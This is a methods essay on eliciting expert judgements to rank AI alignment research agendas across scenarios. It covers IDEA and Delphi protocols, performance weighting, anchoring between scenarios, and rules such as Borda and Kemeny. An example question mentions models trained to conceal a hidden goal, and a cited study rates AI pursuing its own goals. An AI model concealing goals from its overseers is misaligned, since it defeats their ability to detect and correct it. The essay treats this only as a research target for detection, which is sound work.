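The most detailed test took place on the Great Barrier Reef. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked participants to forecast 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and were randomly assigned to eight groups. Only 58 completed the second round, with five to nine in each group. The researchers could check forecasts for only 13 of the quantities, because officials changed how they recorded stranded turtles during the study.

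Groups were clearly more accurate than individuals. After the discussion, the median group had an error score of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for the median individual (lower is better), and six of the eight groups beat three-quarters of the individuals. Discussion also seems to have helped. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% intervals contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, though with 13 questions that difference is just one question.

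The study had no control group, so people may have improved just because they answered twice. Dalkey's students at RAND didn't improve overall when they answered again without feedback, which makes this less likely. Participants showed little sign of giving in to the group. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, so stubbornness may have been the bigger problem.

Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Colleagues' nominations may also have been skewed. Colleagues named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but women's 80% intervals, which were somewhat wider, contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's. An alignment panel that recruits mainly through nominations could easily miss some of the best judges.

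In the reef study, pooling all 58 people gave no better results than the average group of five to nine. The health-research exercises needed 45 to 55 people for a stable ranking, but ranking is a different task from forecasting. A moderate error can be acceptable in a forecast of one quantity but still reverse the order of two closely rated agendas. If individual ratings of an agenda have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of nine ratings has a standard error of about 0.67 (2 ÷ √9), and the average of 49 has one of about 0.29. A half-point lead is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference with nine panellists than with 49. Adding people doesn't remove mistakes that they all share, which may be why the larger group did no better in the reef study.

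The pooling method also affected the intervals. The simplest method averages everyone's lowest values and, separately, everyone's highest values. If one panellist says 10 to 20 and another says 60 to 70, this gives 35 to 45, a range that both consider implausible. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities. When Hemming and colleagues reanalysed the reef data with 90% intervals, the median group's intervals contained the truth 77% of the time with the first method and 85% with the second. The second method gave much wider intervals, but it suits an alignment panel better because two camps may have entirely different futures in mind.

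IDEA's developers had earlier refined the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes four years of data from 150 participants and 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. Participants worked in groups of about ten. About three-quarters of those who answered at least four questions had better accuracy scores after discussion. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), reports that IDEA did well against both a simple average and a prediction market, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

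The repliCATS project comes closer to alignment, because its participants judged research. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) had five groups of five people estimate the chance that each of 25 published findings, mostly from psychology, would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Counting estimates above 50% as predictions that a finding would replicate, the pooled estimates were right for 84% of the findings. Earlier surveys and prediction markets had been right 61% to 86% of the time on other sets of findings. A finding that replicated had about a 94% chance of getting a higher estimate than one that didn't. Fraser and colleagues urge caution, since most participants were psychologists and some may have known the results.

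The project also showed that IDEA can handle many questions. Participants assessed 3,000 findings in 18 months, and groups in the workshops took less than half an hour per finding on average. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes using the same protocol to review papers for journals. Like ranking agendas, that would involve judging how good research is as well as predicting what will happen to it.

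### Giving an agenda panel something to check

All these tests used questions whose answers somebody could look up later, but a ranking of agendas has no such answer. Hemming and colleagues intend IDEA for judgments about facts, not values. Parts of the ranking do depend on facts that someone could observe if the scenario came true, so a panel could forecast those facts and use ratings only for the rest.

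For interpretability, a question might read:

> Assume this scenario. By the end of 2028, will one team's interpretability tools have found the hidden goal in at least eight of ten models that another team trained to conceal one?

Panellists give one probability with the funding they expect in the scenario and another with an extra $10 million. They then rate from 0 to 10 how much good it would do to reach the milestone. If reaching it is what matters about the agenda, then

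value of the extra money = (probability with it − probability without it) × benefit

Here are invented averages for one scenario:

| Agenda | Probability without the money | Probability with it | Benefit if reached | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 40% | 50% | 6 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 20% | 26% | 9 | 0.54 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 80% | 84% | 7 | 0.28 |

Evaluations are the most likely to succeed but come last, because they would probably succeed without the money. Their last place depends mainly on the probabilities, since even the maximum benefit of 10 would raise their value only to 0.40, still below the other two. The order of the top two is much less secure, because interpretability would come first if panellists rated the benefit of oversight 5 instead of 6. The facilitator should therefore have the group discuss that benefit rather than whether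 the evaluations will work.

Milestones are easier to write for interpretability than for agent foundations, so a panel that counted only milestones would favour research with measurable results. Agendas without a sensible milestone should keep their plain ratings and be labelled accordingly. The formula also gives no credit for partial success, such as tools that found seven of the ten hidden goals.

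Organisers can also ask the panel to forecast whether researchers will reach the milestone with the funding they actually get. They can check this forecast in 2028, which will show whether the panel understood at least the pace of the research. They can't check the effect of the extra money in the same way, because they will never see the same world both with and without it.

Asking for two probabilities for each of ten agendas in each of four scenarios makes 80 questions, but the guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 in a day of meetings. A more realistic plan is to cover only the five agendas nearest the funder's cut-off and the two most important scenarios, which makes 20 questions. Larger panels can divide the questions between groups.

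### Weighting panellists by their answers to test questions

Some panellists will be better judges than others, and the pooled estimate could give the better ones more weight. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Experts answer 10 to 15 *calibration questions*, whose answers they don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

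These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert with 20 questions, about one true answer should fall in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. If six fall in the lowest and six in the highest, the expert was far too confident. A statistical test gives each expert a calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. A second score rewards experts for concentrating their probability on a narrow range, since otherwise they could do well by giving enormous intervals. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a threshold, often 0.05, may get no weight.

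Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies when tested on questions that had played no part in setting the weights. Hemming and colleagues report a higher figure, 76 of 78 studies, but those comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. The method remains in regular use, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 new studies to the 33.

The benefit was modest on the reef data. Only 23 of the 58 participants scored above 0.05 for calibration. Performance weights gave narrower intervals than an equally weighted average of the distributions, with about the same calibration. Versions of the model that choose the threshold to get the best score gave some groups best estimates that were worse than the median individual's. Those versions can also give nearly all the weight to one or two people, so an alignment panel's results might mostly reflect the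 opinions of two interpretability researchers.

A 2019 study of ice sheets by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues shows how the classical model works with scenarios. They asked 22 experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100 if the world warmed by 2°C and if it warmed by 5°C. The pooled median was 26 centimetres at 2°C and 51 at 5°C. The experts put a 5% chance on more than 81 centimetres at 2°C and more than 178 at 5°C, so they were also less certain about the warmer scenario.

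Calibration questions have to be about the real world, and experts' answers about a hypothetical one can't be scored in the same way. Someone who understands today's ice sheets very well may know less about how they would behave after 5°C of warming. The problem is worse in alignment, where a panellist could be excellent at predicting next quarter's benchmark results but have no special insight into which research would matter in a world where AI does most of the work.

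Skill seems to carry over between similar questions. In the third year of the geopolitical tournament, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters into one group without telling them. That group did better than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hanea and colleagues see no reason to expect skill to transfer between different kinds of task. They also warn against weighting people by citations, self-ratings or anything else except past performance. The repliCATS team has tried other substitutes for past performance, including how many different reasons a person gives and how willing they are to change their mind. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* sets out formulas for weighting people in this way.

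Good calibration questions would be hard to write for an alignment panel. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough for the Great Barrier Reef, even though scientists monitor it extensively, and panellists who answer from home can look up anything public. An alignment panel could use unpublished results from a few laboratories, or forecasts that resolve within six months. The organisers should apply the weights only to panellists' probabilities of reaching milestones, because the test doesn't measure how well they judge benefits. If weighting all panellists equally changes the ranking, the organisers should publish both versions.

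### Meeting in person or online

Whether experts answer in person can affect what they say. Gregory Nemet, Laura Diaz Anadon and Elena Verdolini compared 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the cost of five energy technologies in 2030. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best-case costs than those who answered online or by post, possibly because an interviewer pressed them to consider unlikely outcomes. But the elicitations used different experts, and statistical adjustments may not have removed every other difference between them. Hanea and colleagues know of only a handful of studies that compare the two formats and think there is too little evidence for a strong recommendation.

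For a scenario-by-scenario ranking, keeping the format the same across scenarios matters more than which format is used. If panellists discuss the short timeline at a workshop and the long one by email a month later, a difference between the rankings could come from the format rather than the timelines. If some panellists can't attend, the organisers should at least have each person answer every scenario in the same format.

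Workshops tend to make participants more willing to accept the result, according to Hemming and colleagues, but they are expensive. Email discussions are cheap and let people take part from anywhere, though some arguments may go unfinished because a participant is busy. If there is money for only one meeting, it makes sense to collect the first estimates online and use the meeting for the discussion.

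### Choosing between IDEA and Delphi

No large experiment seems to have compared the two methods on questions like these, so the choice depends mostly on practical differences.

| | IDEA | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low by email, high for workshops; every group needs a facilitator's time | Low per person, but someone has to sort and summarise hundreds of rationales |
| Panel size | About 5 to 12 per group, so a large panel needs several groups | One panel can have 50 people or several hundred |
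| Scope for discussing readings | High, because panellists can question each other until they understand the difference | Limited to written replies between rounds |
| Exposure to dominant voices | Some during the discussion, though the final estimate is private | Little from individuals, though the majority's view can still sway people |

IDEA can be run with few resources. The reef study used a conference call, email and electronic forms, and one facilitator passed comments around all eight groups every day for ten days. The study took five weeks in total.

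Dominant voices are a bigger worry in a field as small as alignment. Junior researchers give their second estimates privately, but they may still be afraid to raise objections during the discussion, and the other panelists can't consider objections they never hear. A typed discussion under code names helps. At a workshop, the facilitator can read out the written reasons from the first round before anyone speaks, so that even the least popular arguments are heard.

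For a ranking of ten agendas in four scenarios, Delphi is the better method for the main set of ratings because it can include enough people to distinguish agendas with fairly similar ratings, and they can answer when it suits them. IDEA is better for the remaining questions, such as why two camps disagree about interpretability in the short-timeline scenario, or whether a milestone is achievable by 2028. A panel of 48 could use both methods by completing the first Delphi round together, then splitting at random into six groups of eight to discuss the most disputed agendas. If four groups rank interpretability above scalable oversight and two rank it below, the funder should treat these agendas as roughly equal.

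## Preventing and detecting anchoring between scenarios

In both Delphi and IDEA, a panellist rates the same agendas several times, once for each scenario. Someone who has just given interpretability a 7 for a short timeline probably still has that 7 in mind when they rate it for a long one. If this moves the second rating closer to the first, the two rankings will be more alike than the panellist's opinions are, and a funder may conclude that timelines hardly matter.

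### How one answer affects the next

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people who estimate by adjusting an initial value usually adjust it too little. The initial value can be irrelevant to the question, or it can come from the person's own incomplete calculation. In a scenario panel, it would be the panellist's rating of the same agenda in the previous scenario. It is easier to subtract a point from that rating than to work out from scratch how useful the agenda would be in the new scenario.

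Panellists may also want to look consistent. Someone who has just written a paragraph on why interpretability is essential may be reluctant to rank it eighth on the next page, even if nobody will know who wrote either answer.

Panellists may also make the opposite error and exaggerate the differences between scenarios, because being asked for the same ten ratings under two headings suggests that the organisers expect the answers to differ. When answering one question changes the answer to the next, survey researchers call it a *consistency effect* if the answers become more similar and a *contrast effect* if they become more different.

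The organisers can't detect either effect from one panellist's answers. A panellist who rates scalable oversight 6 in both scenarios may have anchored, or may think it equally useful in both. The organisers have to compare panellists who answered the scenarios in different orders.

### Experiments with reviewers, patients and surgeons

In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) expected to find anchoring among experts but did not. They asked 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students, to review a fake paper. Half saw its main result as a working animation. The other half saw only the first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended that a technical fault had frozen the graph, had them reload the page and let them revise their scores.

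The reviewers who saw the frozen graph first gave the paper's evidence an average of 1.91 out of 4, then raised this to 2.39 after the correction. Those who saw the animation from the start gave it 2.35, so the evidence scores showed no sign of anchoring. The first group's average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 for the other group, which closed about three-quarters of the gap. The remaining quarter could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real anchoring effect of that size.

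This result is not very reassuring, for two other reasons. First, reviewers who learn that they saw a broken graph have a reason to discard their first score, while a panellist's rating for the short timeline is still correct for that timeline. Second, among the reviewers who felt least confident, revised scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for similar reviewers in the other group. This is weak evidence, with only 13 people in each of these subgroups, but it is relevant because few alignment researchers will feel confident about a scenario they have just read about for the first time.

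Question order had a larger effect in a real Delphi. *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment within a survey about what trials of oesophageal cancer surgery should measure. In the first round, 116 patients and 71 health professionals rated 68 outcomes from 1 to 9. Some participants, chosen at random, received the patient-reported outcomes, which concern quality of life, before the clinical outcomes. The rest received the clinical outcomes first.

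The median patient rated 66% of the patient-reported outcomes as essential (7 or more) when these came first, and 89% when they came after the clinical ones. Patients rated about 97% of the clinical outcomes as essential in either position. Those who had just rated nearly everything essential seem to have carried on doing so. As a result, 16 of the 38 patient-reported outcomes qualified for the next round only among patients who saw them last, and none qualified only among patients who saw them first.

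The professionals seemed to do the opposite. They rated a larger share of clinical outcomes than of patient-reported outcomes as essential. The gap was 10 percentage points when each type came first and 18 when each came last. This looks like a contrast effect, and Brookes and colleagues suggest that very knowledgeable people may be more prone to it. But the effect of order among professionals was far from significant (p = 0.36), so the difference may be due to chance.

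Order also affected who replied. Before any reminders, 83% of the professionals returned the version that began with patient-reported outcomes, but only 52% returned the other version. An alignment panel could have the same problem if sceptics open the form, find a scenario set in 2028 on the first page and close it. The organisers should record dropouts separately for each order.

Order mattered a great deal in this trial, even though the patients answered by post. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing such lists of outcomes, mentions a contrary argument that order matters little in written surveys because people have more time to think. However, the patients rated different outcomes one after another, not the same outcome under different assumptions. Organisers can't infer from either experiment how large the anchoring effect would be in a scenario panel, so they need to measure it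 in their own.

### Measuring the pull

Suppose that panellists who think about each scenario from scratch would give agenda X an average of 7 for a short timeline and 3 for a long one, and agenda Y a 4 for both. Suppose also that everyone's second answer is 70% their own view and 30% their first answer. Half of the panel, chosen at random, sees the short timeline first, and the other half sees the long one first. These invented numbers give the following averages:

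| | X, short | X, long | Y, short | Y, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Short timeline first | 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Long timeline first | 5.8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both groups together | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |

For the group that sees the short timeline first, X's rating in the long scenario is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. That puts X ahead of Y, although everyone in the group thinks Y is better in that scenario. If the whole panel had answered in this order, the published ranking would be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the data.

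With both orders, the organisers can estimate the pull, because the group that saw the long timeline first gives an uncontaminated answer for it:

pull = (second answer − uncontaminated answer) ÷ (first answer − uncontaminated answer)

For X in the long scenario, the pull is (4.2 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3) = 0.3. The short scenario gives the same result, (5.8 − 7) ÷ (3 − 7) = 0.3. A contrast effect would make the pull negative. For example, if the first group had rated X 2.2 in the long scenario, the pull would be −0.2. The calculation works because random assignment makes the two groups' real opinions about equal on average.

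Real data would be much noisier. With 24 people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 1.2-point gap between 4.2 and 3 has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Anchoring is also unusually easy to detect in X, because its real rating changes by four points. If it changed by two, the gap would be 0.6, about the same as the standard error. Anchoring can't be detected in Y, because its first answer and its uncontaminated answer are the same.

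The organisers should therefore estimate a single pull from all the agendas together. They can plot the formula's numerator against its denominator, with one point per agenda, and measure the slope. To see how uncertain the slope is, they can resample panellists rather than individual ratings, since one person's ten ratings aren't independent.

It is also best to compare the groups on first-round answers only, as Brookes and colleagues did. Once panellists see the group's answers, those who gave X an unanchored 3 see a group average of 3.6 and may move towards it. The anchoring then affects everyone, and comparing the groups no longer measures it properly.

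### The two scenarios in the 2026 Delphi

Noetel's Delphi study of AI risks is a useful case because each expert judged the same risks under both business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. According to MIT FutureTech, whose researchers helped run the study, the severity question began "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is each of the following levels of harm".

When experts assumed mitigations, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale (median 0.44). Each fall was statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the falls would also be significant if every expert habitually lowered the second answer a little.

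The estimated probability of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. It fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, by 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 8 for AI that pursues its own goals. Noetel's team offers three explanations: experts may think mitigations work better against these risks, mitigations for them may already be under way, or high ratings may have more room to fall. The team acknowledges its design can't distinguish between these.

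Anchoring is a fourth possibility. It would shrink every fall by the same proportion, so if it shrank them by 30%, the falls in the experts' real opinions would be 0.51 to 0.76 points (0.36 ÷ 0.7 and 0.53 ÷ 0.7). A contrast effect would make the published falls larger than the real ones.

A habit of adjusting answers by round numbers could also produce falls of about this size. An expert who moves 10 percentage points of probability from "catastrophic" to "negligible" lowers the average severity by 0.4, whatever the risk. During the study, one panellist noticed that their own answers about overreliance on AI shifted by about 5 points between the scenarios, and asked how much cognitive bias there was in choosing a round number like 5 or 10.

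However, the experts didn't subtract the same amount from every risk. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation started with similar probabilities of catastrophe, 16.6% and 18.0%, but fell to about 7% and 11%. The groups of experts who rated these two risks only partly overlapped, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the experts thought about what mitigations could achieve. Anchoring also isn't the only explanation for the narrow range of falls. The phrase "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" doesn't specify which risks would get the most effort, so experts had little reason to make large distinctions.

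Randomising the order of the scenarios would have helped to settle this, but neither the paper nor the text of its supplement mentions doing so or reports results by order. The feedback and questionnaires in the later rounds may also have made experts' answers for the two scenarios less independent. The supplement's example of feedback puts comments on both scenarios under one heading with one summary, and the questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in.

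A new study could separate the explanations as follows:

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Mitigations work better against some risks | Specify the measures, and have a separate group judge how well each would work against each risk |
| Mitigations are already under way | Ask what measures experts assumed under business as usual |
| High ratings have more room to fall | Compare risks that start at the same level, or ask for a number without an upper limit, such as expected deaths |
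| Anchoring or contrast | Randomise the order, and compare people's first answers with the changes between their own two answers |
| The form invites a lower second answer | Give some experts business as usual twice, the second time in different words |

Suppose that first answers alone put a risk's severity at 3.5 under business as usual and 2.9 with mitigations, a difference of 0.6. If the average expert's own two answers differ by only 0.44, the pull of the first answer on the second would be 1 − 0.44 ÷ 0.6, or about 27%. Data on a single risk would be too noisy to establish this. The risk of weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, and if individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, splitting the raters in half would give the 0.6 a standard error of about 0.22. Combining all 24 risks would help, but not as much as 24 independent tests, because the same experts rated many of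 the risks.

The last test in the table doesn't need many people. If severity falls even though the scenario hasn't changed, the form produces some of the difference. An alignment panel can run the same test with two versions of a short-timeline scenario that differ only in wording.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the order | Spreads the pull evenly and lets the organisers measure it | Almost none online, but the pull is still there |
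| One scenario per panellist | Removes the pull | Far fewer ratings for each scenario |
| Separate days | Panellists may forget their earlier numbers | More dropouts, and news between sessions can change opinions |
| Hide answers for other scenarios | Prevents copying | People can still remember, and can't correct an accidental mismatch |
| Reasons before numbers | Makes panellists think about the new scenario first | Another few minutes for each scenario |
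| Ask only for changes from a baseline | Far fewer answers | The baseline becomes an anchor |

Randomising the order of scenarios should be the default. Four scenarios have 24 possible orders, but a panel needs only four: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these, every scenario appears once in each position and immediately follows each of the others once. Each panellist should keep the same order in every round.

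Several other precautions take little effort to add. The form can hide a panellist's ratings for other scenarios but show their earlier ratings for the current one, which they need when revising. Panellists can also write one sentence about what would matter most for research in that world before they give any numbers. None of the experiments above tested these precautions, so they are sensible guesses, and the organisers should still estimate the anchoring.

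Holding the two sessions on separate days is harder to justify. If a company releases a surprising model between them, panellists may change their minds about both scenarios, and that change will look like a difference between the scenarios. Randomising the order of the scenarios across panellists prevents the news from biasing the comparison towards one scenario, but adds noise.

**Changes from a baseline.** Christopher Karvetski and colleagues have people give one baseline set of judgments and then state only what each scenario would change. *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning* (Stewart, French and Rios, 2013) reviews the family of methods theirs belongs to, which combine scenario planning with scoring options against several criteria. With ten agendas and four scenarios, a panellist who changes three ratings in each scenario gives 22 answers (10 + 4 × 3)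 instead of 40.

However, starting from a shared baseline can shrink the differences between scenarios. Suppose the baseline rating for agenda X is 5 and the pull is again 30%. X gets 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 for the short timeline and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 for the long one, so the difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. Randomising the order of the scenarios wouldn't reveal this, because everyone starts from the same baseline. The organisers would need to give half of the panel a different baseline. An unchanged rating is also ambiguous, just like an unchanged answer on a pre-filled form.

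The method is therefore a poor choice for the main comparison between timelines. It makes more sense for small variations on a scenario that panellists have already rated in full, such as the same short timeline with governments more willing to intervene, because most ratings probably should stay the same in those cases.

**Showing each panellist only one scenario** removes anchoring between scenarios completely, but reduces precision. If 48 people all rate an agenda in four scenarios, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2, each scenario's average has a standard error of 2 ÷ √48, or about 0.29. If the 48 people are split evenly between the scenarios, each scenario gets 12 ratings and the standard error doubles to about 0.58.

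Comparing scenarios gets harder as well. When the same people answer both, someone who rates everything generously does so twice, and their generosity cancels out of the difference. When different people answer, it doesn't. To measure the difference between two scenarios equally precisely, a split panel needs this many times as many people:

2 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's ratings of an agenda in the two scenarios. If it is 0.5, the split panel has to be four times as large, so matching 48 people would take 192. If it is 0.8, the panel has to be ten times as large. These figures account only for random error. Anchoring also raises the correlation, which makes the repeated answers look more precise than they are. A split panel also can't show how many individuals would swap two agendas when the scenario changes, because nobody rates them in both.

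If 10 on the scale means as much good as the best use of the money in any scenario, a panellist who has seen only one scenario can't apply it. Brookes and colleagues similarly object to relying on first answers, because people may not be able to judge how important one outcome is without considering the others. A partial solution is to have everyone read all the scenarios before they rate anything. They then know what the scale covers but have no earlier numbers to anchor on.

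Organisers who randomise the order of scenarios can still analyse the results as a split panel by using only each person's answers for their first scenario. Whether they should depends on the size of the pull. In the agenda X example, with two scenarios and 48 people, using all the answers gives a standard error of about 0.29, but a 30% pull also shifts X's average for the long timeline by 0.6 points, from 3 to 3.6. The typical error is then 0.67 (the square root of 0.29² + 0.6²). Using only first answers gives a standard error of 0.41 and no such shift, so it is better. With a 10% pull, the shift is only 0.2 points and the typical error is 0.35, so using all the answers is better.

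For these numbers, the two methods are equally good when the pull is about 14%, or about 29% for an agenda whose rating changes by two points instead of four. The organisers won't know the pull precisely, and a small panel can have a pull even if a test finds no significant effect. They should therefore choose the main method before seeing the results and calculate the ranking both ways. If X leads Y for the long timeline using all the answers but trails it using only first answers, they shouldn't claim to know which agenda is better in that scenario.

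## Turning judgments into one ordering per scenario

After deciding which answers to count, the organisers have a table of ratings for each scenario, with a row for each panellist and a column for each agenda. They need a rule to turn each table into an ordering. Different sensible rules can put different agendas first, and a small panel's ratings often don't justify any order among the top few.

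### Four orderings from one panel

Suppose nine panellists rate dangerous-capability evaluations (E), scalable oversight (O), interpretability (I) and agent foundations (F) for one scenario. The numbers are invented, and the panellists in each row give identical ratings.

| Panellists | E | O | I | F | Their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | E, O, I, F |
| Three | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | O, I, E, F |
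| Two | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 | I, O, E, F |

The usual rules produce four different orderings from these answers:

| Rule | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Mean rating, or number of first places | E, O, I, F |
| Median rating, or median rank | O and I tied, then E, F |
| Borda count | O, E, I, F |
| Pairwise majority, Kemeny's rule or Plackett-Luce | O, I, E, F |

Evaluations have the highest mean rating, (4 × 9 + 5 × 5) ÷ 9 = 6.8, compared with 6.3 for oversight, 5.8 for interpretability and 1.6 for foundations. They come first because four people rate them far above everything else. The median, or middle rating, is only 5 for evaluations, and it would stay at 5 even if those four people gave a 10. Oversight and interpretability both have a median of 6.

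The other rules use only each panellist's ordering of the agendas. Counting first places gives evaluations four, oversight three and interpretability two. Five panellists prefer both oversight and interpretability to evaluations, but they split their first places between the two.

The Borda count also uses the lower places. With *n* agendas, a panellist's first choice gets *n* − 1 points, the second *n* − 2, and so on down to 0:

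Borda score = sum over panellists of (*n* − rank)

Oversight gets 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 21 points, evaluations 17, interpretability 16 and foundations 0.

Pairwise majority compares agendas two at a time, placing the one more panellists prefer above the other. Oversight and interpretability each beat evaluations by 5 to 4, and oversight beats interpretability by 7 to 2. All three beat foundations by 9 to 0. Evaluations therefore rank third, although they had the highest mean.

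Majorities can also go round in a circle. If three panellists answer E, O, I and O, I, E and I, E, O, then evaluations beat oversight, oversight beats interpretability and interpretability beats evaluations, each by 2 to 1. Kemeny's rule deals with this by trying every possible ordering and choosing the one with the fewest disagreements:

disagreements = sum over pairs of the number of panellists who would reverse that pair

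The nine panellists have 2 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 10 disagreements with the ordering O, I, E, F, compared with 11 for the Borda ordering and 12 for the mean-rating ordering. Four agendas have only 24 possible orderings, and ten have about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check. Several orderings can tie for the fewest disagreements, as they do in the circular example.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A panellist picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. Each agenda has a *worth*, *w*, and its chance of being the next choice is its share of the total worth still available. The probability of the ranking E, O, I, F is therefore

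*w*(E) ÷ [*w*(E) + *w*(O) + *w*(I) + *w*(F)] × *w*(O) ÷ [*w*(O) + *w*(I) + *w*(F)] × *w*(I) ÷ [*w*(I) + *w*(F)]

Software finds the worths that make the panel's rankings most probable. Here the worths are 0.54 for oversight, 0.24 for interpretability and 0.22 for evaluations, so the last two are nearly tied.

The estimated worth of foundations shrinks to zero because all nine panellists put it last. A worth of zero would mean that no expert would ever rank it higher, and we can't conclude that from nine people. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a software package for the model, avoids the problem by adding comparisons with a hypothetical item. *Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) does something similar, in effect giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an average competitor.

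Plackett-Luce also assumes that the odds of choosing one agenda over another don't depend on what else is on the list. This is doubtful if the list contains two similar agendas, such as two kinds of interpretability, because people who like one will probably place both near the top.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid all such conflicts. With three or more options, no rule that works only from individual rankings can do all of the following:

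- give a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are
- put A above B whenever everyone does
- make the order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two
- avoid letting one person's ranking decide everything

Borda and Kemeny fail the third requirement. In the example, Borda puts evaluations above interpretability by 17 points to 16. If the organisers drop oversight from the list, interpretability wins by 14 to 13, although nobody has changed their mind about either agenda. Counting first places has the same weakness. If interpretability were dropped, the two experts who ranked it first would put oversight first, and oversight would beat evaluations by 5 to 4.

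Including an agenda can therefore change the relative order of the others. Organisers can check for this by recalculating the ordering with each agenda left out in turn. If two agendas swap places when a third is left out, their order isn't reliable.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to ratings. If a panellist's 6 for oversight means the same amount of good whatever else is on the list, removing interpretability leaves the mean for oversight unchanged. But if panellists stretch their ratings to fill the scale, removing one agenda can change their ratings of the others, which is another reason to give 10 a fixed meaning.

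With such a scale, the mean is the best main rule for a funder who wants to do as much good as possible. Four panellists think evaluations would do far more good than oversight, and the other five think evaluations would do slightly less. Unlike a majority vote, the mean takes the size of these differences into account. However, if the 9s come from people who just tend to give higher scores, the majority ordering is a better guide. The organisers should choose the main rule before they see the answers and publish the Kemeny ordering as a check.

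Ratings and rankings can conflict even when they come from the same person. In a panel studied by Pearce and Erosheva (2022) in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, nine judges scored 18 biology grant proposals openly, and seven of them later ranked their top six in private. Each of the seven ordered between 2 and 22 pairs of proposals one way by score and the other way by rank. Some judges may have changed their minds or felt freer in private. Letting panellists check the order their ratings produce should at least remove the accidental conflicts.

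### How far the panel agrees

Kendall's *W* measures agreement between whole rankings, from 0 (no overall pattern) to 1 (identical rankings). To calculate it, add up the ranks that each agenda received:

*W* = 12*S* ÷ [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

Here *m* is the number of panellists, *n* is the number of agendas, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each agenda's total and the average total.

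In the example, the totals are 19 for evaluations, 15 for oversight, 20 for interpretability and 36 for foundations, with an average of 22.5. That makes *S* 257 and *W* 0.63, which looks like fairly good agreement, but the panel agrees on little except that foundations should be last. For the top three agendas alone, the average is 18, *S* is 14 and *W* is only 0.09.

A few obviously weak agendas can therefore give a divided panel a fairly high *W*, so organisers should also calculate *W* for just the agendas near the funder's cut-off. A low *W* doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. The panel here has three groups, and the members of each agree perfectly with one another, but nine people who answered almost at random could have a similar *W*.

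### Panellists who rate only some agendas

How to treat an agenda that an expert left blank depends on why they left it blank. Pearce and Erosheva (2025), in *Bayesian Rank-Clustering*, call a ranking *partial* if the person considered every option but listed only their favourites, and *incomplete* if they considered only some of the options. In a partial ranking, the person ranks the unlisted agendas below the listed ones, whereas an incomplete ranking contains no information about the agendas they didn't consider.

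Some voting systems treat every unranked option as tied for last. Zhang (2026) objects in *Ranking with Confidence* that this turns a lack of knowledge into disapproval. Suppose only 10 of 40 panellists know agent foundations, and all 10 rank it first of four agendas. If the other 30 are counted as ranking it last, it gets 30 of a possible 120 Borda points. Zhang instead compares each pair of agendas using only people who ranked both, then scores each agenda by adding up the shares who preferred it. Agent foundations would then get the highest possible score.

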